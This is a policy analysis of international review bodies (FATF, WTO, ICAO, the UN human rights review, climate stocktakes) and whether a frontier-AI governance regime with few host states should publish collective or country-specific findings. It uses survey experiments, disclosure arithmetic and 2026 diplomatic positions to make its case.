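| UN human rights review | One state | Recommendations | Other states | State accepts or declines each one | Every member for three rounds; United States absent since 2025 | 48% of first-round recommendations at least partly carried out |
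| FATF | One country | Grades and a list | Other governments, by consensus | Banks may add checks or withdraw | About 200 jurisdictions committed | More laws; estimated loss of capital from nothing detectable to 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Doing Business | One country | Score and rank | World Bank staff | Attention from investors and ministers | No consent needed | Some real reforms, some gaming |
| Climate Action Tracker | One country | Grade | Private researchers | None | No consent needed | No documented change of policy |
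| AI Safety Index | One company | Grade | Experts chosen by a campaign group | None | Five of nine companies answered the survey | Unclear |

### Whether named reviews lost more states

On a simple count, reviews with country-specific findings have not lost more states than the collective stocktake. The stocktake and the human rights review have each lost one state for now, the United States. Nicaragua has stopped cooperating with the human rights review. China returned to its IMF consultations after about two years, and Turkey and South Africa stayed in FATF while on its grey list.

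This count doesn't isolate the effect of naming states, because several of these bodies give them other reasons to stay, such as protection for exports, loans or the risk of being listed for refusing an evaluation. The human rights review gives them no such reasons, so its attendance record is the best evidence against a broad claim that naming reduces participation, although the review is also one of the mildest.

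Since January 2025, the United States' choices about which bodies to work with have matched what it gets from each one much more closely than whether that body names countries. It has abandoned both the global stocktake, which does not name countries, and the human rights review, which examines them individually, but it still works with the WTO and FATF, which also name countries.

The Paris Agreement's wide membership may also owe little to anonymity. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, attribute it to obligations that were flexible and hard to enforce. They took this explanation from earlier theory and did not test it, but it fits the history at least as well as anonymity does.

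A government can avoid a bad finding by leaving or, less visibly, by pledging so little that it cannot fail. There is now some direct evidence of the second. For *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, Fransen and Meckling (2026) interviewed 40 policymakers and experts who had helped design NDCs. Concern for credibility led governments to set lower targets, because they expected other countries to hold them to whatever they promised. This concern was strongest in the largest emitters and in less democratic states. An interviewee from a one-party state said that officials there probably expected the same government to be in power in 2050, so they had to be sure they could deliver. Another, from a democracy, described a president who assumed that nobody would hold him accountable in 2030.

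The correlations rest on a few countries, and officials may prefer to describe a weak target as a prudent one. Interviewees also said that governments pledged more for other reasons, such as attracting climate finance or improving their country's standing. Still, governments were cautious even though the official stocktake cannot name them, presumably because they expected campaigners, private raters and other states to name them. Leaving a large emitter unnamed in one official document may therefore do little to make it pledge more.

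Naming states can also encourage them to join if it includes praise. In *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, Egel (2025) tested how people responded when other countries praised or shamed their country over a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise increased support for joining, but shaming did not. The biodiversity review's success stories, which name countries, may therefore be more useful for encouraging participation than they seem.

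When a state leaves an agreement, more may be lost than the reports it would have filed. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) describes survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emission controls if the country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement lets each country set its own goals. If membership has this effect, a review that drives a state out also weakens public support for action there.

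### Pressure in a laboratory game

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), 195 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game for money in groups of five. Each player had 20 chips, five worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid each player in the group €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, to zero if the group contributed all 100.

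Each chip after the fiftieth reduced the chance of the loss by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. A player who gave up a €1 chip got back €0.45 in total, while the group gained €2.25. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did best by keeping the expensive chips and hoping others would give theirs.

The players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In some groups they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. Depending on the version, they gave the grades after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end.

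Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most, by 19%, in the groups that graded at the end, but this increase could have been due to chance (P = .112). It reduced the average risk of the loss from 84% to 62%, so it would matter if it were real. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that grading harmed cooperation.

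The timing of the grades affected what players rewarded. Before anyone had contributed, the average grade was 2.1, and players who pledged more got better grades. At the end the average was 3.6, and among players who contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades, because many had broken their promises. Reviewing climate pledges soon after governments make them could similarly reward governments for promises they later break.

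In every group, with or without grades, players could see what each of the others had pledged and contributed. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding grades to information about individual players, and we can't infer from it what happens when reviewers report only a total. The players also knew one another only by letters, so a bad grade could do little harm to anyone's reputation outside the game. Since nobody could refuse the review, the game tested only the pressure claim.

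### Voters and diplomats on foreign criticism

A government may care more about its own voters than about other governments. In four survey experiments, Tingley and Tomz tested how American voters respond to foreign criticism. In the first, run in autumn 2018, 2,884 adults read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. They were then randomly assigned to read that the country had passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or laws that would cut them by 25%. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

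| What the United States did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism made a clear difference only when the government had partly kept its promise. Most people already disapproved of doing nothing, and most approved of a kept promise whatever foreigners said. Without criticism, a government that moved from a 5% cut to the full 25% would gain only 9 points of approval. If other countries criticised the 5% cut but not the 25% cut, it would gain about 30. This is some of the best evidence for the pressure claim, since many real governments have probably done something but too little.

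A shamed government can limit the damage, though. When it apologised and promised to do more, the loss of approval for a 5% cut shrank from 22 points to 8, while defiance only reduced the loss to 16. Criticism reduced approval by 24 points among Democrats but only 15 among Republicans, so it would have less effect on a president who depends on Republican votes.

In the fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, criticism reduced approval by 13 to 19 points, and whether the critics were American allies made no clear difference. Terman and Voeten had found that governments in the human rights review accept recommendations more readily from politically close states. Climate policy may differ from human rights in this respect, or voters may care less than diplomats about who the critics are.

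These experiments measured how people react once they know about the criticism. Many would never hear of it, as the little attention given to the WTO's reviews of China in the United States suggests. The participants also gave opinions on a short, invented story, which is very different from a government changing its energy policy.

*Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 910 experienced diplomats and other experts involved in designing the agreement. The respondents thought that naming and shaming works best on countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% supported using the Paris transparency reports to compare countries' efforts, and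 57% expected this to have a substantial effect on their own country's climate policy. The researchers concluded that naming and shaming would probably have the least effect in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

Experts' expectations are weaker evidence than a record of what governments did, and these experts may favor a system they helped build. But they know how their own governments react to criticism, and their answers were not very favorable to the Paris system. Those answers suggest that naming countries works best for keeping willing ones on course.

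Fransen and Meckling found in interviews that less democratic governments worried more about missing a target and responded by promising less. Foreign scrutiny evidently affects these governments too, but naming them could make their pledges more reliable without making them more ambitious.

Respondents in the 2023 survey preferred to leave the naming to scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that such organisations exist to get countries to cooperate and do not publicly condemn them. Carlton thought campaigners and the media were better at condemning countries publicly. An official review may therefore have more influence by supplying facts for others to use than by criticising countries itself.

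### When criticism backfires

Foreign criticism can also make people defend their government. Snyder (2019) argued in *Backlash against human rights shaming* that outsiders who appear to condemn local practices are likely to provoke anger and resistance. Researchers have since tested this in several countries, with mixed results.

*International rankings and public opinion* (Efrat and Yair, 2022) studied how Israelis responded to an American ranking of countries' efforts against human trafficking. A demotion from the top tier to the second did not change Israelis' support for action against trafficking, but a demotion to the third and lowest tier reduced it. *Do international rankings affect public opinion?* (Cavari, Efrat and Yair, 2024) found that Israelis accepted good rankings of their country on human rights and the environment and tended to dismiss poor ones. In another Israeli experiment,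 *Whose critique matters?*, criticism from foreigners and from the Jewish diaspora caused a backlash, but domestic criticism did not. An international finding might therefore do more good if local campaigners present it. Israel receives an unusual amount of foreign criticism, however, so its citizens may be quicker than most to reject it.

Brazilians reacted less strongly. Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin (2022), in *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, found that people with a strong attachment to their nation were more likely to reject foreign criticism of its climate policy. But most of these nationalists did not want the country to defy its critics by doubling down, according to the researchers' own summary, New Security Beat's *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?*

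Most such experiments show criticism to people who might never have chosen to read it. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, first asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three news stories they would like to read, then randomly gave them either an American attack on China's early response to COVID-19 or an article about monster films. About a third had chosen the criticism, and reading it had little effect on them. Among the rest, who were more nationalist on average, the criticism raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by almost 5. It hardly changed their opinion of how China had handled the outbreak, but made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into it.

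This backlash was small and rather odd, since people rallied to their government but also wanted it investigated. Backlash also depends on who sees the criticism. A government that controls the news can censor a finding it fears, or broadcast a hostile one to the people most likely to resent it.

Defiance can also affect public opinion abroad. *Does defiance work?* (2026) tested how Americans react when Japan or China rejects criticism of its human rights record. Defiance increased support for Japan, an ally, but not for China. In both cases it reduced support for the people whose rights were in dispute, so a government may weaken its critics by refusing to give way.

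Backlash seems most likely when the critic is a rival or the label is severe. Most of these studies used criticism from a particular country or an outside ranking. A dry finding from a review the country had agreed to might provoke less anger, but they did not test that.

### States choose their reviews

Another problem with comparing existing reviews is that governments chose which ones to accept. Suppose a body offers to grade ten governments. The four with poor records refuse, and the other six join, get decent grades and stay. All ten join an anonymous review, but one later leaves after a change of president. A comparison of departures would favour the graded review, which lost no members, even though grading kept four governments out.

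Governments also tend to accept strict reviews where they already want much the same thing. FATF's founders wanted to keep drug money out of banks before anyone was grading their efforts, and exporting countries generally want to know about other countries' trade barriers. Governments' interests differ more over who should cut emissions, and they have kept the official findings on that subject mild. A strict review may therefore seem effective because its members would have acted anyway.

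The same doubt applies to reporting. Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices* suggests that more ambitious climate policies may lead countries to report better, rather than the other way round. Critics also choose whom to shame, and Tingley and Tomz point out that governments and campaigners first weigh a country's behaviour, institutions and alliances. If shamed countries later do worse than others, that may be because critics picked the hardest cases. The survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning criticism at random, but they study individuals' opinions instead of governments' decisions.

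The table also omits designs that governments rejected, such as the early assessment of climate pledges that they dropped in Lima. It includes only reviews that states could tolerate, so it probably understates how much they dislike being judged.

The dispute over China's currency is more informative than most comparisons between reviews because the IMF staff's opinion stayed the same and only the threat of a formal label was new. It is strong evidence that a label can lead a review's largest members to stop taking part, though the evidence comes from one country in one dispute.

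### Features that matter more than naming

Reviews that name states have had very different results, so naming alone cannot explain them. Several other features seem to explain more of the difference.

Governments accept being named more readily when every country is reviewed. Israel, for example, stayed away from the human rights review after an inquiry into Israel alone. Some countries can be reviewed more often than others, as at the WTO, but listed countries can more easily call a list unfair if it has never included a founding member, as with FATF's.

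It also helps to agree on a standard before anyone knows who will fail it, as FATF's members did. But agreeing on general wording may not be enough. IMF members had long accepted a ban on manipulating exchange rates but had no agreed way to measure undervaluation.

In the Magdeburg game, grading affected behaviour mainly through the shared target. Groups that expected grades tended to set higher targets, and players pledged more when the target was higher. Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 chips contributed 70 on average, compared with 59 for the others. This gives some support to settling the common aim early, although groups that were already more cooperative may have chosen higher targets.

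Whether a finding creates pressure seems to depend heavily on whether someone outside the review acts on it. Banks act on FATF's list, and concerns that members raise at the WTO may carry weight because a formal dispute could follow. Where no banks, litigants, courts or voters use a finding, researchers have struggled to show that it changed anything. Japan's response to FATF's public criticism is a partial exception.

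A state that can block a finding can avoid the pressure, as governments did with the IPCC's summary in Berlin and as Russia's partners reportedly did on its behalf at FATF. A formal veto isn't always necessary, since China had none when the World Bank's managers adjusted its *Doing Business* score.

The more a finding can harm a state, the harder that state will try to block it. Negotiators therefore cannot add serious consequences to an existing review and expect its members to behave as before. FATF reduces the problem by setting the standard and the numerical triggers in advance, so a government has to contest its grades instead of the rules. This has worked on many small countries and a few fairly large ones, but it has had no comparable test among the very largest economies.

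## Which kind of finding suits an AI regime with few host states

A collective finding protects a state only if readers can't work out that state's part in it. They usually can't when a climate treaty has nearly 200 parties. Frontier AI is concentrated in far fewer states, so an official total would reveal more about each one.

### What a total reveals

Suppose reviewers report S, the share of the world's AI computing power that operates under some safeguard, such as a rule that developers test new models before release. One state holds a share s of the computing power, and the safeguard covers a fraction c of what it holds. The safeguard covers an unknown fraction r of everyone else's. Then:

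S = s × c + (1 − s) × r

A reader who knows S and s but not r can find the range of c by trying the two extremes of r. If the safeguard covers nothing elsewhere (r = 0), the state accounts for the whole total, and c has its highest value, S/s. If the safeguard covers everything elsewhere (r = 1), c has its lowest value, (S − (1 − s))/s. Coverage must also be between 0 and 1, so c lies between max(0, (S − (1 − s))/s) and min(1, S/s).

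The UN's AI panel reported that the United States has 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If those were shares of the world total and S were 20%, the safeguard would cover at most 27% of American computing power. For a state with 30% of the world total, roughly China's share of greenhouse gas emissions, it would cover at most 67%.

| Reported total | Possible coverage, state with 75% | State with 30% | State with 15% |
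|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0–27% | 0–67% | 0–100% |
| 50% | 33–67% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 80% | 73–100% | 33–100% | 0–100% |

From any of these totals, the public would learn a lot about the United States but nothing about China. Governments would learn more, because each knows its own figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safeguard covers 12% of American computing power, 40% of Chinese and 50% of the rest of the world's. The three would contribute 9, 6 and 5 percentage points, respectively, to a total of 20%.

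Chinese officials can subtract their own 6 points, which leaves 14 for everyone else. The smaller states hold 10% of the world's computing power, so they account for between 0 and 10 of those points, and the United States accounts for between 4 and 14. American coverage is therefore between 5% and 19%. This range is 13 percentage points wide (10/75), and it can't be wider whatever the true figures are. American officials can subtract their own 9 points in the same way, but they learn only that Chinese coverage is between 7% and 73%, a range of 67 percentage points (10/15). The Chinese government would therefore learn far more about American coverage from an anonymous total than the American government would learn about Chinese coverage.

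Statistical offices have a similar problem when one company dominates an industry. If an office publishes the industry's total sales, the second-largest company can subtract its own and get close to the largest company's figure. Under the p% rule, the office withholds a total if all the contributors below the top two add up to less than p% of the largest. Under a dominance rule, it withholds a total if the few largest contributors together exceed a set share. If computing power is split 75, 15 and 10, the smallest contribution is 13% of the largest, so the total would pass the p% rule if p were 10 and fail if it were 15. It would also fail a dominance rule that limited the top two to 85%. These rules apply to amounts, not rates of coverage, but in both cases only the small contributors' figures keep others from working out the largest contributor's.

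An office can often fix the problem by merging a risky figure into a broader category, but a global figure has no broader category to merge into. An office can also round the figure. If reviewers rounded S to the nearest ten points, the range in which Chinese officials could place American coverage would double to about 27 points. The public could still infer from a rounded 20% that the safeguard covered no more than a third of American computing power.

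The shares are uncertain because the list behind them covers only a fraction of the world's clusters. This uncertainty has little effect on the public's inference. With S at 20%, the limit on American coverage would be 33% if the true American share were 60%, and 25% if it were 80%. China's estimate of American coverage is more sensitive to the shares. If China's share stayed at 15%, the range would be 42 points wide with an American share of 60%, but only 6 points wide with a share of 80%.

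Some collective findings avoid the problem. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, which is a finding about the science and implies nothing about any one government. A count of parties with a testing law also reveals little about any one state, because it weights Luxembourg and the United States equally, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of the risk. Vague wording such as "safeguards remain uneven" fits almost any set of facts. But a qualitative finding can still reveal facts about individual states. "No state requires testing" describes every state, and "most computing power has no safeguard" implies that less than 67% of American computing power has one.

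### The case for collective findings

If the United States left an AI agreement, the remaining members would hold about a quarter of the world's computing power. If China left, they would still hold 85%, but an American government would be unlikely to accept limits that no longer applied to its main rival. Either state could therefore make the agreement ineffective by leaving, which no single country can do to the Paris Agreement. A review that makes either state even slightly more likely to leave puts the whole agreement at risk.

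The two main host states, the United States and China, are rivals in AI, so each would have reason to see criticism of itself as strategic. American officials could use a finding that China's safeguards were weak to argue for tighter controls on chips, and China could use a finding that American safeguards were weak to present itself as the more responsible leader. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly shared interests in aviation and nuclear power, which makes international bodies in those fields easier to run. They found the interests of powerful states more divided over AI.

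Some of the facts a reviewer might need to judge a government's oversight properly are also security secrets, such as how well developers protect their models from theft or which dangerous abilities testers have found. Trager and colleagues give the example of a technique that makes training ten times more efficient. A regulator might need to know about it to set sensible limits, but sharing it with an international body could leak it to competitors and hostile governments.

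The arithmetic weakens this case but does not defeat it. Governments often tolerate something everyone knows as long as no official body has declared it. China tolerated IMF staff calling its currency undervalued, but stopped cooperating when the same opinion might become a formal label. The US government might similarly accept a total that let anyone work out US coverage, but object to a sentence that began "The United States has failed".

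### The case for country-specific findings

With so few host states, one or two of them are responsible for any shared shortfall. If every country except the United States went from no coverage to full coverage, the share of the world's computing power under safeguards would rise by only 25 percentage points. Even with full coverage everywhere else, reaching 80% would require safeguards on at least 73% of American computing power. An official who reports that "the parties" must do more is asking nearly 200 governments to fix a problem that most of them can't affect.

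Governments outside the host states still need to know whose conduct a finding describes. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have none. People in those countries use AI models anyway. A finding that averages American and Chinese conduct does not help a Kenyan regulator decide whether hospitals may rely on a model from either country.

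Rivals also need country-specific facts, because each wants to know that the other is complying. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, notes that the Kyoto Protocol exempted China from emission cuts, and that American politicians turned against the treaty partly because of this. An AI agreement that imposed costs on American companies and reported only totals would invite the same complaint. China could also learn more about the United States from a total than the United States could learn about China, so an American government might be better off if both published their figures.

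Naming host states would probably do more to inform other governments, and to reassure the United States and China about each other, than to force either to change. Most of the countries that would read the findings depend on American or Chinese AI and can't easily punish either country. The survey experiments on foreign criticism of climate policy suggest that American voters might react, but the Chinese government can keep a finding out of the news.

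The two cases conflict more over judging each host state than over reporting what it has done. That reporting provides most of the benefits to other governments, but most of the risk to participation seems to come from an official body declaring that a state has not done enough.

### Six designs

No one has tried any of these designs on frontier AI as part of a binding agreement, so the ratings below are inferences from the reviews in other fields.

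| Design | Participation | Pressure | Secrecy | Resistance to interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Easiest to accept | Weak | Good towards the public, poor towards rivals | Weak, since hosts supply the data and can dispute definitions |
| Named facts without judgement | Fairly easy if the facts are few and agreed | Moderate if others use them | Good if negotiators choose the facts carefully | Fairly good where outsiders can check |
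| Closer review of large hosts | Harder | Moderate | More exposed | Fairly good if a fixed rule sets the timing |
| Findings on developers | Mixed | Strong on companies, weaker on states | Poor if foreign inspectors enter firms | Depends on access |
| Certification of national oversight | Hardest | Strongest | Good if national regulators inspect firms | Weak if the hosts run the certifier |
| Collective official report with independent scoring | Easy | Weak to moderate | Good | Good, since no government controls both |

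### Totals and named facts

Many researchers have proposed bodies that could publish either collective or country-specific findings. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions, several modelled on the IPCC. One, from Mulgan and others, is for a Global AI Observatory with a database of incidents, a registry of important AI systems and an annual report. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to negotiate a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared categories of risk and minimum rules on disclosure. None of these bodies would have to judge a state, but whoever writes their rules would have to decide whether to publish figures by country.

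Collective totals would be easier to negotiate than country-specific findings, but less useful. They also leave a lot of room to argue over definitions. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds for regulating a model that range from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A dominant host could improve the world total considerably by persuading negotiators to count a weaker safeguard, even if its developers changed nothing.

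Facts about named countries would work better if negotiators agreed on a short list that revealed no secrets. For each country, the list could include how many frontier models its developers released, how many of those a government body tested before release, whether the law required the tests, and how many serious incidents the government reported. It should leave out the weaknesses that testers found and the details of how companies protect their models.

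Some of this is already public. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the American government's testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. Reviewers could list such facts beside their Chinese equivalents without comment.

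They would soon reach a limit, though, because the order classifies the process for deciding which American models count as frontier models. A report that the United States tested 12 models means little if nobody outside the government knows whether 12 or 40 qualified. Reviewers could use their own definition, but the two countries would argue over that definition.

Better information about hardware would help here. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry that gives each specialised AI chip a unique number, so that an international body could track where the chips are and who owns them. The registry would replace estimates based on news reports with something closer to an inventory. Both large hosts would probably regard parts of it as secret, and military clusters would almost certainly be missing.

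### Closer review of the largest hosts

The WTO reviews the largest traders most often, and negotiators could apply the same rule to the states with the most computing power. For example, reviewers could examine host states every three years, or every year if they have more than 10% of the world's computing power. This is an extrapolation from trade, and the AI proposals discussed here do not include it.

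The WTO's review intervals would be too long for an AI regime. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's AI panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to nine times between reviews three years apart, and two or three times between yearly reviews.

On present figures the 10% rule would select exactly two states, and either could object that the rule is just a way of naming them. Reviewing every host state in some form would help, because the rule would then set only how often and how deeply each is reviewed. The large hosts might also want something in return for closer scrutiny. Trager and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and suggest that an AI body could do the same. A government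 may accept closer scrutiny more readily if it has a seat on the board that decides how reviewers work, though it could also use that seat to interfere with the reviews.

### Findings about developers

Companies make most of the decisions that a review of frontier AI would examine, so it may make more sense to report on companies than on countries. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a developer to pause. Private groups already grade companies but have no power to inspect them.

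A state may find it easier to accept a finding about a company because it is not formally a finding about the government. But the distinction is weak. If auditors found serious problems at three of China's leading developers, few readers would blame only the companies. American officials may similarly see an order to pause an American model as an attack on a national industry.

Secrecy is the larger obstacle. To judge a frontier model's safety, auditors usually need detailed access to how the developer built it. Trager and colleagues think secrets would probably spread if an international body inspected the most advanced firms. They would let it monitor firms directly only when the host state asks, as a service to governments that can't afford their own regulator. That would help smaller host states, but the most important companies are in the two countries least likely to ask.

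The state of testing also limits these findings. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Auditors could report with some confidence on whether a company ran the tests it had promised, but with much less confidence on whether its model was safe.

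### Certification of national oversight

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Governments would first agree on minimum standards. Each state might then have to license developers, large data centres and any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The organisation would check whether each state had adopted the standards and could enforce them, but it would not inspect companies. The state's own regulator would deal with them, acting as a "firewall" between their secrets and the international staff.

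The certificate would have commercial value because participating states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In a stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually need political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, but here the restrictions would already be law, so governments would need political will to avoid applying them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) also discusses monitoring jurisdictions, with FATF and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies as examples.

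Aviation is the most developed of these models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments' oversight of their airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes eight elements that auditors look for: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a competent authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, continuing inspection, and a way to resolve problems that inspectors find. Auditors ask standard questions about each element. Every finding concerns one question and lowers the state's score.

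States audited between 2022 and 2024 scored about 69% on average, but only 57% on resolving known safety problems, their weakest area. FATF has also found that governments pass laws more easily than they enforce them. An AI audit that checked only whether states had passed laws would miss similar failures to enforce them.

Almost every state takes part in ICAO's audits. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO (2025). Ten activities in the latest three years were postponed at the state's request. Anyone can compare countries' scores using ICAO's online tool, *Safety Audit Results*. Large states are audited too. The Air Current reported that an audit of the American regulator found no "significant safety concern", a term that refers to poor oversight by a state and not necessarily to an unsafe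 airline.

ICAO's member states had time to get used to being examined before the public could easily compare them. Governments founded ICAO in 1944, but its universal audits began only in 1999. When Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described the system, 87 states had agreed to publish something. Seventy had posted at least a short summary, and the other 17 had agreed only to publish excerpts from the second cycle of audits.

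The audits have consequences because individual governments can act on them. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must account for a large part of this decline, so it is weak evidence that the audits improved safety.

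Certification would be harder to make work for AI. Access to the American market gives aviation audits much of their force, but in AI the United States is also the state whose oversight matters most. To enforce a ban on American AI, other countries would have to give up many of the best models and most of the world's known computing power. A ban on Chinese AI would be easier to imagine, so China might see certification as another form of American export control. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

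The American government would probably score poorly today against a version of ICAO's eight elements. Its June order rules out mandatory licensing, and the government can access unreleased models only with companies' consent. China might do better on paper, since it has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023. An American government that ranked below China in the first official audit would have a strong incentive to leave the regime, even if Chinese enforcement turned out to be weak.

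Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left the stronger version, others might follow until only a weaker agreement, or none, remained. They also suggest that a small group could start and expand later. Certification therefore seems better as a goal for governments to work towards than as a first step.

### A collective official report with independent scoring

Climate policy already combines an anonymous official stocktake with private grades for individual countries, and AI has a rough version of the same arrangement.

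This division of labour is defensible. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its work as a source of evidence. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) similarly argues that governments should ask which functions several institutions could perform between them, instead of asking which existing institution to copy for AI.

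Outside scorers are also hard for a government to control, because it has less influence over a university in another country than over an international secretariat that needs its money. If scorers in several countries published their methods and graded the same facts, the government would find it harder to dismiss a bad result as a rival's propaganda.

The arrangement works less well without country figures. AI raters depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, and an official report that contained only totals would add little to that. If it also included the short list of named facts, independent groups could make the judgements that governments won't let an official body make. Combining the two designs looks better than using either alone, although the Climate Action Tracker's record suggests that good data and clear grades may still not change a government's policy.

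### Where governments stood in late 2026

President Trump set out the American position to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but opposed international rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" regulation instead. The first wording would leave room for strong national rules, but the second would not. Neither version clearly rules out publishing facts, but both rule out certification with trade penalties.

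At the same talks, President Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Supporting cooperation commits China to little while the United States refuses it, so his call is weak evidence that China would accept reviewers. The timing was also poor, because days earlier the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

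China has put more effort into its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at the end of the month. The agreement's stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI. Xinhua's reports of the signing mention no procedure for reviewing members.

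If WAICO did review them, a collective total would hardly conceal China's result. China would hold three-quarters of the organisation's computing power even if the other members held 5% of the world's, which is probably generous. That is the same share as the United States has of the world total, so a report of 20% coverage would again mean at most 27% for China.

The United States has been building its own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring AI growth at a June summit, held as part of an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. Kazakhstan belongs to both that initiative and WAICO. Smaller states may not want to choose between the two, which gives them some reason to prefer a review that neither large host runs.

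Tanner and colleagues report that when France hosted the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce, who discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Governments may find it easier to negotiate findings about developers if the developers take part in the talks, but the lunch did not commit anyone to being reviewed. China is not in the G7, so an arrangement made there would also leave out one of the two main host states.

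UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, when he opened the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Tanner and colleagues. Later that month he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The principle is fair, but a few countries can still prevent the rest from governing AI.

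The UN has no obvious place to negotiate such a system. The Global Dialogue brings all its members together, but Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a non-negotiating format. It meets next in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that. In consultations before the first session, governments' top priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments might therefore join a review mainly for the assistance that came with it. ICAO helps states correct the problems its auditors find, and an AI body could do the same.

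### What governments could start with

Given these positions, a treaty that judges or certifies the two largest host states is unlikely in the next year, but a factual report that names them is still possible. The UN panel has already published computing shares and model counts by country without either government's approval. Its next annual report, which will inform the New York meeting, could add what is publicly known about testing, incident reporting and legal duties in every host state.

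Smaller host states could voluntarily go further, as countries did in the early years of aviation audits. Britain, France, Canada or South Korea could invite reviewers to examine its AI regulator and agree to publish a summary. Host states other than the United States and China together hold about 10% of known computing power, so auditing them would do little directly about the largest risks. But the audits would let reviewers develop a standard and learn which questions expose secrets before anyone tried to apply the standard to a state that could end the review by leaving.

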